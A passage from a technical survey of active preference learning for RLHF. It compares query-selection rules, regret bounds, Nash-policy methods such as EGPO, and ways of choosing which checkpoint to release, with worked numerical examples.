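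This result depends on scoring the worst prompt. Averaged over the million prompts, the loss is about 0.00001. A developer who cares about average quality can ignore the example, but one worried about a rare and dangerous request probably shouldn't.

In experiments, the rule outperformed random selection. On film reviews, where a classifier supplied the preference for positive text, a reward model trained on 5% of the data was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The final GPT-2 model, trained with 10% of the data, beat its random-selection counterpart 60 to 40. The result was the same with Gemma-2B on dialogue prompts. But for that test, Das and colleagues assembled a training set with many close calls and few easy ones, which they say highlights the value of careful selection. The advantage might be smaller on ordinary data.

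High uncertainty about a pair's reward gap isn't enough to make its label informative. If C's expected reward were −3 instead of 1, with the same standard deviation, B against C would still be the most uncertain pair. But if the gap equaled its expected value, B would win more than 99% of the time, and the information score would fall from 0.29 to 0.01. A learner that chose pairs by this score would switch to A against B.

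### Leaving out pairs whose order is already clear

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, raise a different objection to choosing pairs by width alone. Suppose the confidence interval for a reward gap runs from 3 to 7. It's wide, but the order of the two responses isn't in doubt. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrow, and the order is still unknown. They therefore subtract the estimated gap:

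remaining uncertainty = (half the width of the confidence interval) − |estimated gap|

A positive score means that the interval contains zero. With intervals of two standard deviations on each side, the first set of beliefs in the example gives 1.02 for A against B, 1.01 for A against C, and 1.53 for B against C, so the first query is again B against C. With the sharper beliefs, all three scores are negative. The beliefs then give a confident order for every pair, and a developer could stop paying for labels.

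They give a case where the saving is large. In it, d pairs share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. One pair has a reward gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A learner that chooses by width spreads its labels over all the pairs until it has resolved the hardest one, which takes about d/ε² labels. If it subtracts the estimated gap, it can stop labeling the easy pairs early, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the two methods need about 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

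Zhao and Jun also analyse a second algorithm, which plans whole batches of queries. The confidence bound behind its guarantee is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence which pairs the learner queried. So after the adaptive part of the run, the learner queries every pair from its main rounds again and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone.

Both algorithms aim to put every pair in the right order. Zhao and Jun defend this aim because a reward model that identifies the best response may still confuse the second with the third. That is a fair point about reward models, but if B and C were nearly tied, the learner would use most of its labels on them, which is the waste that Yue and colleagues warn about. Putting B and C in the wrong order would add almost nothing to the KL-regularized loss, and a developer who releases A doesn't need to know their order. Zhao and Jun leave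 open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

### Aiming at improvements to the current policy

Neither of these approaches asks whether the policy would ever give the responses it compares. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, build this into the bonus. In each round their learner does the following:

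1. Draw one response from the previous round's policy and one from the current policy, and collect a label.
2. Choose the reward function that maximizes (log-likelihood of all labels so far) + α · (largest gain over the current policy that this reward function would allow, after the KL penalty).
3. Use the policy that is optimal for this reward function in the next round.

The bonus is optimistic, as in VPO and XPO, but the baseline for the gain is different. VPO uses a fixed calibration policy as the baseline and draws both responses from the current policy. Li and Yan show how this can fail.

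Their example has one response with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. With probability 4/9, both responses in the first query are bad, so the label provides no information about the good response's reward. The most optimistic reward function then assigns the good response the lowest possible reward and a bad response the highest, because this maximizes the apparent gain over the calibration policy. The next policy almost never gives the good response, so the learner compares the two bad ones again.

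So the learner is uncertain about the gap between each bad response and the good one, but it keeps collecting labels on the gap between the bad ones. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 1/2 short of the best penalized value for

½ · exp(R_max/β)

rounds, where R_max is the top of the reward scale. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1 this is about 11,000 rounds.

A natural fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so the labels cover the gaps the bonus depends on. XPO does this with the reference policy. The fix fails if that policy is weak, for the same reason Chen and colleagues changed samplers during the run. In Li and Yan's second example, the rewards are 0, R_max and R_max − 2, and the reference policy nearly always gives the response with reward 0. Both good responses beat it every time, so the learner can't tell them apart and gives them equally often.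 At β = 0.1 and R_max = 10, this loses about 0.93 per round. If the reference policy gives each good response once in 10,000 times, the problem can last for 10,000 rounds, although the proof guarantees this only with probability 1/64 and a loss of 0.01.

Using the current policy as the baseline addresses both problems. The opponent improves along with the learner, and the labels compare the responses that the bonus has just made attractive with those that the learner was giving before. Li and Yan prove that the cumulative KL-regularized regret is of order

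T^((β+1)/(β+2))

with factors that are polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and log T. For 10,000 rounds the expression is 100 at β = 0, 125 at β = 0.1 and 464 at β = 1, so a heavier penalty slows learning. The growth is much faster than the log T of greedy sampling, but there's no factor of exp(1/β). They conjecture that any algorithm has to accept a slower rate in T to get rid of the exponential factor.

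A poor reference policy does less damage here too. Suppose that whenever people clearly prefer one response to another, the reference policy produces the preferred one at least 1/κ times as often as the other. (This κ differs from the one in the bound for the most uncertain pair.) The regret bound then grows with κ only as κ^β. At β = 0.1, a κ of 10,000 multiplies the bound by about 2.5.

The theorem covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. Its bound grows at least with the square of the number of responses, so it is too loose to be useful for a language model. It also bounds the total regret over the run, not the regret of the final policy. The theorem is better evidence that the pairing is sensible than that it works at scale.

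### Random guesses at the reward

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also pair one response from the new policy with one from the previous policy, but they replace the bonus with a random guess at the reward. When the guesses are centred on the current estimates, the cumulative average regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors, where κ is again one divided by the smallest slope. When they are centred on zero, the shortfall of the final policy is of order √(κd³/T), but the regret during the run may grow in proportion to T. They leave open whether one algorithm could have both guarantees.

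The first set of beliefs shows the difference. This table gives the share of queries that go to each pair, including rough imitations of the other randomized rules. The optimistic rules add one standard deviation to each expected reward:

| Rule | Same response twice | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy against the reference | 38% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Optimistic policy against the reference | 44% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
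| Optimistic policy against the greedy policy | 39% | 11% | 13% | 38% |
| Two random guesses centred on the estimates | 41% | 36% | 14% | 9% |
| Two random guesses centred on zero | 35% | 17% | 21% | 28% |

Optimism makes the first policy give C more often, because C is the least certain. When the first policy is paired with the reference policy, which also gives mostly C, 31% of all queries compare C with itself. Replacing the reference policy with the learner's earlier policy reduces this to 20%.

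If the learner centres its guesses on the estimates, it favours querying A against B, the pair that could change the release. If it centres them on zero, it ignores that C looks worse and spreads the queries more evenly. Centring on zero seems the poorer choice with so few labels left, but it's safer if the estimates are badly wrong.

Annotators can't label one pair, wait for the model to train and then label the next, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give a batched version. The learner generates unlabeled candidate pairs until together they would add a fixed proportion of new information. It then selects the most informative of them one at a time, so that pairs covering the same features don't crowd out others, and sends the selected pairs to the annotators. The number of batches grows only like d · log T. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, this version reached the highest reward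 with considerably fewer labels than the version that queried every pair. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues haven't tested it on language models.

### Evidence from a language model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used uncertainty-guided queries to train a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. The reward model has several small output networks on top of one shared language model. The outputs differ most where the labels leave the reward most uncertain, and the learner uses this disagreement to choose which two responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training with 200,000.

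The tenfold saving in labels can't all come from the choice of pairs, because the offline learner took every response from the starting model, whereas the new algorithm sampled from a policy that kept improving. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to every training signal, which stopped the collapse in quality they saw in earlier online methods. The often-quoted thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

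The labels came from a simulator, a reward model trained on real human choices, with each winner drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The underlying preferences therefore could not be cyclic or drift over time, as a human annotator's might. The score was the win rate against the starting model, which was a weak opponent by the end of training. Even so, the saving is far larger than noise could produce, and earlier work on active queries had reported gains of two to five times.

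Zhang and colleagues give a reason to measure uncertainty from the data collected. If a few labels rate a kind of response poorly, the policy soon stops producing it, and an average over the policy's own responses no longer reflects how few labels that kind of response has. In the example, a learner that had seen C lose twice might never produce it again.

### Rules and warning signs

A developer can spot most of these failures in the record of past queries, without knowing the true rewards.

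Developers can find duplicate pairs by looking for responses with nearly the same content. A policy that always chose the most likely token would give the same response twice, so Asghari and colleagues reduce duplication by drawing each token at random from the five most likely.

Win rates show which pairs are lopsided. At a win rate of 95%, a label carries 19% as much information about the reward gap as it would at 50%, and at 99% it carries 4%. The developer should check win rates for each prompt, because an overall rate of 75% can combine prompts where the two sides are evenly matched with prompts where one side almost always wins.

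The order of a pair is settled when the estimated gap is several standard errors from zero. If B has beaten C in 40 of 50 comparisons, the estimated gap is 1.39 with a standard error of 0.35, so more labels would only refine the size of the gap.

Labels close to an even split are harder to interpret. They may mean that the policy has converged on good responses or that it is comparing equally poor ones. An occasional comparison with a different opponent, such as an older version of the model, would help distinguish the two cases.

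| Objective | Query rule | What the rule wastes | Sign of trouble in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or strong regret | The favourite against itself, after some exploration | Every repeat, if the favourite is wrong | Most pairs are duplicates, and some alternatives have only a handful of labels |
| Weak regret | The favourite against its likeliest challenger, as in Winner Stays | Rematches with challengers that have clearly lost | The favourite keeps beating the same few responses |
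| KL-regularized suboptimality | Current policy against the reference policy | Duplicates, and contests with poor responses | The current policy wins nearly every time |
| KL-regularized suboptimality, with a poor reference policy | Current policy against the previous one | Pairs that barely differ, once the policy changes slowly | Duplicates increase while the policy still loses to other models |
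| Preference regret | Current policy against a sampler that the learner replaces at intervals | Contests with an outdated sampler | The win rate against the sampler stays close to 100% |
| Duality gap | Current Nash policy against the opponent that might beat it | Opponents that always lose | The opponent hardly ever wins, and some pairs of common responses have no labels |
| Shortfall of the released response on the worst prompt | The most uncertain pair on the most uncertain prompt | Lopsided pairs, and gaps between poor responses | One side always wins, and the favourite seldom appears |
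| Correct order of every pair | The pair with the largest remaining uncertainty | Near-ties that don't affect the release | Hundreds of nearly even labels on one pair |
| Accurate reward gaps | The pair with the highest information score | Extra precision that the released policy doesn't need | Settled pairs come up again and again |

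## Choosing the policy to release, and what a small regret guarantees about it

A training run produces a series of saved models, but the developer releases only one. Most regret bounds apply to the whole series, so the developer needs a way to get a single policy from it.

### From cumulative regret to one policy

Suppose a run has a cumulative regret of 400 after 10,000 rounds. A policy picked at random from the run's 10,000 then has an expected shortfall of 400/10,000 = 0.04. Theorists call this online-to-batch conversion, and Chen and colleagues use it to turn a bound on total regret into a bound on the number of comparisons needed. Halving the expected shortfall takes four times as many rounds if total regret grows like √T, and slightly more than twice as many if it grows like log T.

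A single policy picked at random can still be bad. Since the shortfalls average 0.04, at most half of the policies can have a shortfall above 0.08. If the developer picks seven at random, the chance that all seven have shortfalls above 0.08 is below 1%. She can then compare the seven using fresh labels.

A small average regret implies almost nothing about the last policy. Suppose one learner in the running example gives C for the first 200 rounds and A for the remaining 9,800, while another gives A for the first 9,800 rounds and C for the last 200. Both have a cumulative regret of 400, but the first learner's last policy has a shortfall of 0 and the second's has a shortfall of 2. A regret bound that holds for every run length doesn't rule out a bad last policy either, because an algorithm that never stops exploring can have a bad round at any time, even if such rounds become rare.

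### Averaging probabilities and averaging weights

A developer could release a mixture of all the saved policies instead of just one, answering each request with a policy chosen at random. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 10,000 saved versions take up 140 terabytes. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, consider this prohibitive.

Averaging the weights of the saved models gives a single model of the usual size, but its policy differs from the mixture's. Suppose a model has one weight per response and gives each response a probability proportional to exp(weight). One saved version gives A, B and C probabilities of 89%, 1% and 10%, and another gives them 1%, 89% and 10%. The mixture produces C 10% of the time, but the model with averaged weights produces it 35% of the time.

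Averaging the weights of networks with several layers can change the output even when the networks agree. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same output with weights 2 and 3 as with −2 and −3, since both pairs multiply to 6. Averaging the two pairs gives weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Averaging weights can work when the saved versions are close together, but the regret bound doesn't cover it.

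Reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features are an exception, because averaging their weights also averages their predictions. Das and colleagues can therefore release the policy for their average reward estimate, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also average their estimates over the rounds.

### What developers release in practice

Developers usually release the last checkpoint or the one that scored best on a test. The guarantee for SE-POPO covers a mixture of policies, but Chen and colleagues report results for the single model from the third iteration, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

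If the developer picks the checkpoint with the best test score, the evidence for its quality is that score, not the regret bound. A win rate against the starting model can hide large differences in reward, as preference regret against a weak sampler does. Picking the highest score also biases it upward. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 75% and the developer tests each on a different set of 500 prompts. The highest of the ten scores will be about 78% on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

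### Policies that keep circling

With cyclic preferences, the average policy can approach the Nash policy even though the individual policies never do. Last-iterate convergence means that the individual policies approach it too. Without a guarantee of this, a developer can't simply stop training and release the latest policy.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a different group from the one behind SE-POPO, study repeated rounds of training in which each policy helps to produce the data for the next. In each round the learner maximizes its win rate against a sampler, minus a KL penalty with weight β. Two settings describe the set-up:

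- λ is the share of the sampler's responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed policy.
- α is how far the reference policy has moved toward the current one. At α = 0 the learner always keeps the original reference, and at α = 1 it replaces the reference with the newest model every round.

Take the cyclic example from the section on Nash policies, where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. Let β = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0. Starting from the reference policy, the probability of A after each of the first ten rounds is

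11%, 43%, 31%, 9%, 12%, 45%, 29%, 8%, 14%, 46%

So the released model depends heavily on whether the run stops after round 8 or round 10. But the average probabilities of A, B and C over the first eight rounds are 23%, 36% and 40%, almost the same as those of the Nash policy at this β (23%, 37% and 40%).

The researchers prove that the policies converge from any starting point if

α + λ · m/(2β) < 1

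where m measures how strongly preferences depart from even splits, and is 0.37 in this example. With the original reference and β = 0.1, the condition requires λ below 0.53. Taking half of the sampler's responses from the reference policy is therefore enough to stop the circling. But the learner then settles on 20% A, 48% B and 32% C. This isn't the Nash policy, because the learner is now optimizing against an opponent that is half reference policy.

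For a symmetric cycle, in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, and with uniform fixed policies, they also prove that the policies keep oscillating if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

At α = 1 this is true for any cycle and any positive λ. If a developer always replaces the reference with the newest model, the sequence of models therefore never converges, however large the penalty in each round.

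They also ran these updates on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. Oscillations grew with α and with λ/β across 118 cyclic sets of four responses. This is weak evidence about people's preferences, because the cycles come from the researchers choosing a quality at random for each pair. They applied the exact update to known win probabilities, without training a language model.

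### EGPO: taking a step after looking ahead

EGPO, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, changes the mirror descent update so that the policies themselves converge. Each update has two parts:

1. Compute the policy π′ that an ordinary mirror descent step would reach from the current policy π.
2. Go back to π and take the step again, using win rates against π′ in place of win rates against π.

When preferences form a cycle, ordinary mirror descent updates against the opponent's current policy, so its updates always lag behind the opponent. In the cyclic example, with no penalty and a step size of 1, an ordinary step taken close to the Nash policy increases the distance from it by about 0.5%, while an EGPO step reduces that distance by about the same percentage.

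A KL penalty also pulls the ordinary updates inward, so the look-ahead matters most when the penalty is weak. In the example, ordinary mirror descent converges near the Nash policy for step sizes up to about 9 at β = 0.1, but only up to about 1.8 at β = 0.01. Zhou and colleagues see the same pattern in simulations with exact win probabilities, where mirror descent nearly matches EGPO for larger β and EGPO's advantage is greatest at 0.01, the smallest value tested.

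They prove that after t updates

KL(Nash policy ‖ current policy) ≤ (1 − sβ)^t · (starting KL divergence) + 4σ² · ln(3N)/β

on average, where s is the step size, N is the number of possible responses and σ² measures the noise in the estimated win rates. The first term shrinks by a fixed proportion with each update, which mathematicians call linear convergence. The noise leaves a constant error but doesn't slow the rate. Several earlier Nash methods guarantee only that the average policy converges. Nash-MD has a last-iterate guarantee, but with a leftover error proportional to s/β even when there is no noise.

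The theorem requires s to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1). With three responses and β = 0.1, s can be 0.14, so reducing the first term to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 325 updates. With a million responses, halving it takes about 14 million updates. So the guarantee is not useful for a language model at realistic step sizes.

The rate also depends on the number of updates, not labels. EGPO doesn't fit a preference model, so it needs new estimates of the win rates for every part of every update. Reducing the noise term to 0.01 in the example would take about 2,200 labels per estimate. Taken literally, the bound would require 4.3 million labels over 325 updates for three responses.

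For neural networks, EGPO replaces the update with gradient steps on a squared loss. The loss compares two responses and adjusts their relative probability according to how each did against a third response from the opposing policy. Other Nash methods typically have to solve a small optimization problem within each update, which in practice they do only approximately. EGPO avoids this approximation error, but in theory it needs the two responses to be drawn uniformly from all possible responses. The implementation approximates this by sampling at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

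Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on Gemma-2-2B with prompts about safety. They trained each algorithm for ten epochs and kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference model:

| Algorithm | Epochs kept | Win rates against the reference | EGPO's win rates against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 5 and 8 | 76.9%, 77.4% | – |
| Mirror descent | 6 and 8 | 72.8%, 71.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
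| Nash-MD | 8 and 10 | 72.8%, 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| MPO | 7 and 8 | 71.9%, 70.2% | 50.6–53.1% |

EGPO does best, although its lead over MPO in direct comparisons is small. The theory was meant to show that the last checkpoint is the one to release. This experiment doesn't show that, because only the checkpoint used for Nash-MD came from the tenth and final epoch.

MPO beats Nash-MD directly but has a lower win rate against the reference, which the researchers take as a sign of non-transitive preferences. This isn't a cycle, since both beat the reference, and it can happen under Bradley-Terry. For example, the earlier policy that gives A 90% of the time and a response with reward −10 the other 10% wins 66% of the time against a policy that always gives B. But against an opponent with reward −3, it wins 89% of the time, while the policy that always gives B wins 98%.

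### Replacing the reference with the newest model

Moving the reference has a different effect when preferences aren't cyclic. Suppose the learner knows the true rewards in the running example, uses β = 1, and replaces the reference with its latest policy after every round. Each round multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(r(y)) and renormalizes. The probability of A is 34% after one round, 66% after two, 86% after three and 98% after five. The policy after k rounds is the same as the policy after a single round from the original reference with a penalty weight of β/k.

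Chen, He and colleagues prove a similar result for win rates. If preferences have the kind of consistent order that Bradley-Terry implies, the policy at α = 1 converges to always giving the best response. If α is below 1, the long-run policy behaves as if the penalty weight were (1 − α) · β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the long-run weight is 0.01.

The SE-POPO experiments moved the reference after every iteration, so three iterations at β = 0.1 amount to roughly one at β = 0.033. This is good for reward if the labels are reliable, but the model loses variety, and a bound on KL-regularized suboptimality measured against the original reference no longer describes the released model. If the reward estimates are inaccurate, the same process concentrates on the wrong response. For example, with estimated rewards of 1.4, 1.5 and 0, the model gives B 83% of the time after five rounds.

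### Temperature-zero regret

Some developers use the learned reward to choose among finished answers instead of releasing a policy that samples one. Kang measures how well the learned reward does that job:

temperature-zero regret = average over prompts of [r(best response) − r(response that the learned reward ranks first)]

Here r is the true reward, and both responses must be ones that the reference policy can produce.

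The "temperature" in the name is β, and setting it to zero removes the KL penalty. Setting a chatbot's sampling temperature to zero is different, because it makes the model give its most likely next token each time. In the running example, A has the highest reward, but the optimal policy at β = 1 gives B 38% of the time and A 34%, so its most likely response is B even if the learner knows all the rewards exactly.

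Kang proves two results for learners that refit the reward exactly after each label. If all the labels compare responses from the reference policy, the expected temperature-zero regret shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. If the learner samples both responses from its current policy, the temperature-zero regret summed over all refits stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts. For the same kind of learner, the known bound on cumulative KL-regularized regret grows like log T.

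The theorems have three main conditions:

- The true reward is one of the candidates that the learner can fit (realizability).
- The set of candidates is compact, so a finite number of them can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy, and rewards vary continuously across responses.
- Under every candidate, the best response to almost every prompt leads all the others by at least some fixed margin Δ.

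The proof uses the margin to turn a question about precise rewards into one about a finite list of choices:

1. If the learner's error on every response is below Δ/2, the right response still ranks first. In the running example Δ is 1, so any estimates within 0.5 of the truth identify A.
2. A finite number of candidates therefore covers every possible way of choosing a response for each prompt. The regret of a candidate is either zero or at least some fixed amount, with nothing in between.
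3. Every candidate with positive regret predicts the labels worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. The chance that such a candidate fits n labels best shrinks exponentially with n.
4. When the learner samples from its own policy, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability within a fixed factor of its reference probability. Each round therefore provides at least a fixed fraction of the evidence that a reference pair would, and the expected regret still shrinks exponentially. The sum over all rounds is finite.

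KL-regularized regret has no equivalent of step 2, because any error in a reward gap changes the probabilities a little and adds a little regret.

### How much the margin assumption asks for

The limit on cumulative regret grows as the margin shrinks. If two responses differ by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels, and each round that ranks the wrong one first adds Δ to the regret, so the total is of order 1/Δ. As with Winner Stays, the regret is bounded on each fixed problem, but no single bound holds for all problems.

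A language model can almost always write the same answer in two ways that differ by a comma, so the exact condition probably never holds. Kang argues that the condition should apply only to responses people can tell apart, since a tiny reward gap produces nearly even labels. That is reasonable, and confusing two wordings of one answer loses almost no reward, but the theorem as stated doesn't treat them as one response.

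The constants are also very large. Suppose the learner in the running example has only two candidate rewards, the true one (2, 1, 0) and one with A and B swapped (1, 2, 0). The theorem then requires about 3 million comparisons between reference responses to guarantee an expected regret of 0.01. A direct calculation with likelihood ratios shows that about 290 are enough.

At β = 1, the limit on the online learner's regret is about 355 billion, although each round adds at most 2. Much of this comes from a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest reward in absolute value after Kang shifts each candidate so that its average under the reference policy is zero. Here B is 1.5, so the factor is about 163,000 at β = 1 and e¹²⁰ at β = 0.1. The regret therefore stays below a fixed limit however long the run, but that limit grows exponentially in 1/β as the penalty gets lighter.

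An appendix covers general preferences for a finite number of responses and candidates, and its limit is much smaller. For the same two candidates it is about 470, although in units of win probability. Here, each response's score is its win rate against the Nash policy of the penalized game. When preferences are cyclic, zero temperature-zero regret doesn't guarantee that a policy is hard to beat. In the cyclic example at β = 0.1, A has the highest score, about 57%, so a developer who always gives A has zero temperature-zero regret, even though C beats A 60% of the time.

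### Kang's simulation

Kang reuses Wu and colleagues' simulation with six fixed responses. In the online test, the learner collected 200 labels, one per round. Kang averaged 50 runs for each of three penalty weights (1, 1/2 and 1/3). The temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, and the cumulative regret curves levelled off.

In the offline test, Kang repeated the experiment 200 times with up to 1,000 comparisons between reference responses. An exponential curve fitted the logarithm of the average regret with an R² of 0.875 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.656 for a curve proportional to 1/n. This supports the theorem, but the exponential curve had an advantage because it has two adjustable parameters and the 1/n curve has one. At 100 comparisons, the fitted regret was already about 0.0001.

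Kang says the simulation doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions. The true reward has a margin of 0.27 on every prompt, but one candidate reward gives all six responses zero, so they tie. The fitting software also finds the best candidate only approximately.

The way Kang chose the problem raises a further doubt. The program drew random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which first happened on the 47th draw. A uniform margin of that size was therefore unusual, even with only six responses.

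### Two estimates, two numbers

Temperature-zero regret and KL-regularized suboptimality can disagree about which reward estimate is better. This table gives both for the running example at β = 1. It also gives the expected true reward when the model samples one answer, and when it samples eight and returns the one that the learned reward ranks first:

| Estimated rewards of A, B, C | Temperature-zero regret | KL-regularized suboptimality | Reward of one sampled answer | Reward of the top-ranked of eight |
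|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.97 |
| 1.8, 1.2, 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 2.00 |

KL-regularized suboptimality is the relevant measure if the model samples its answers and the developer values staying near the reference policy for its own sake. Estimates of 1.4, 1.5 and 0 put A and B in the wrong order, but the sampled answers are only slightly worse than with estimates of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.

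Temperature-zero regret matters more for a product that generates several candidates and returns the top-ranked one. The same mistake now lowers the reward by almost a full point, because the product returns B nearly every time. Temperature-zero regret doesn't match this product exactly, because the product can return A only if A is among the candidates. With estimates of 1.8, 1.2 and 0, eight samples don't include A about 8% of the time.

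The estimates 4, 1 and 0 rank the responses correctly but greatly overstate A's lead. The policy they produce has the worst KL-regularized suboptimality in the table but the highest reward in both of the last two columns. A developer who uses the penalty only because she distrusts the learned reward should therefore also check the reward without the penalty, preferably measured with new labels.

### Whose preferences the guarantee refers to

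In all of these guarantees, the "true" rewards and win probabilities are the labeler's. Suppose an AI judge in the running example favors long answers and C is long, so the judge labels as if the rewards were 2, 1 and 2.5. A learner whose temperature-zero regret is zero always returns C, and users lose 2 points of reward on every answer. More labels from the same judge do not correct this, because they favor C too.

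The ground truth in EGPO's language-model experiment was a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, so the 77% win rate reflects that model's preferences. Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing it with human annotators or larger models. Human annotators have the same limitation when their tastes or knowledge differ from those of the users. To detect the difference, a developer has to collect some labels from the model's users on the prompts they actually send.
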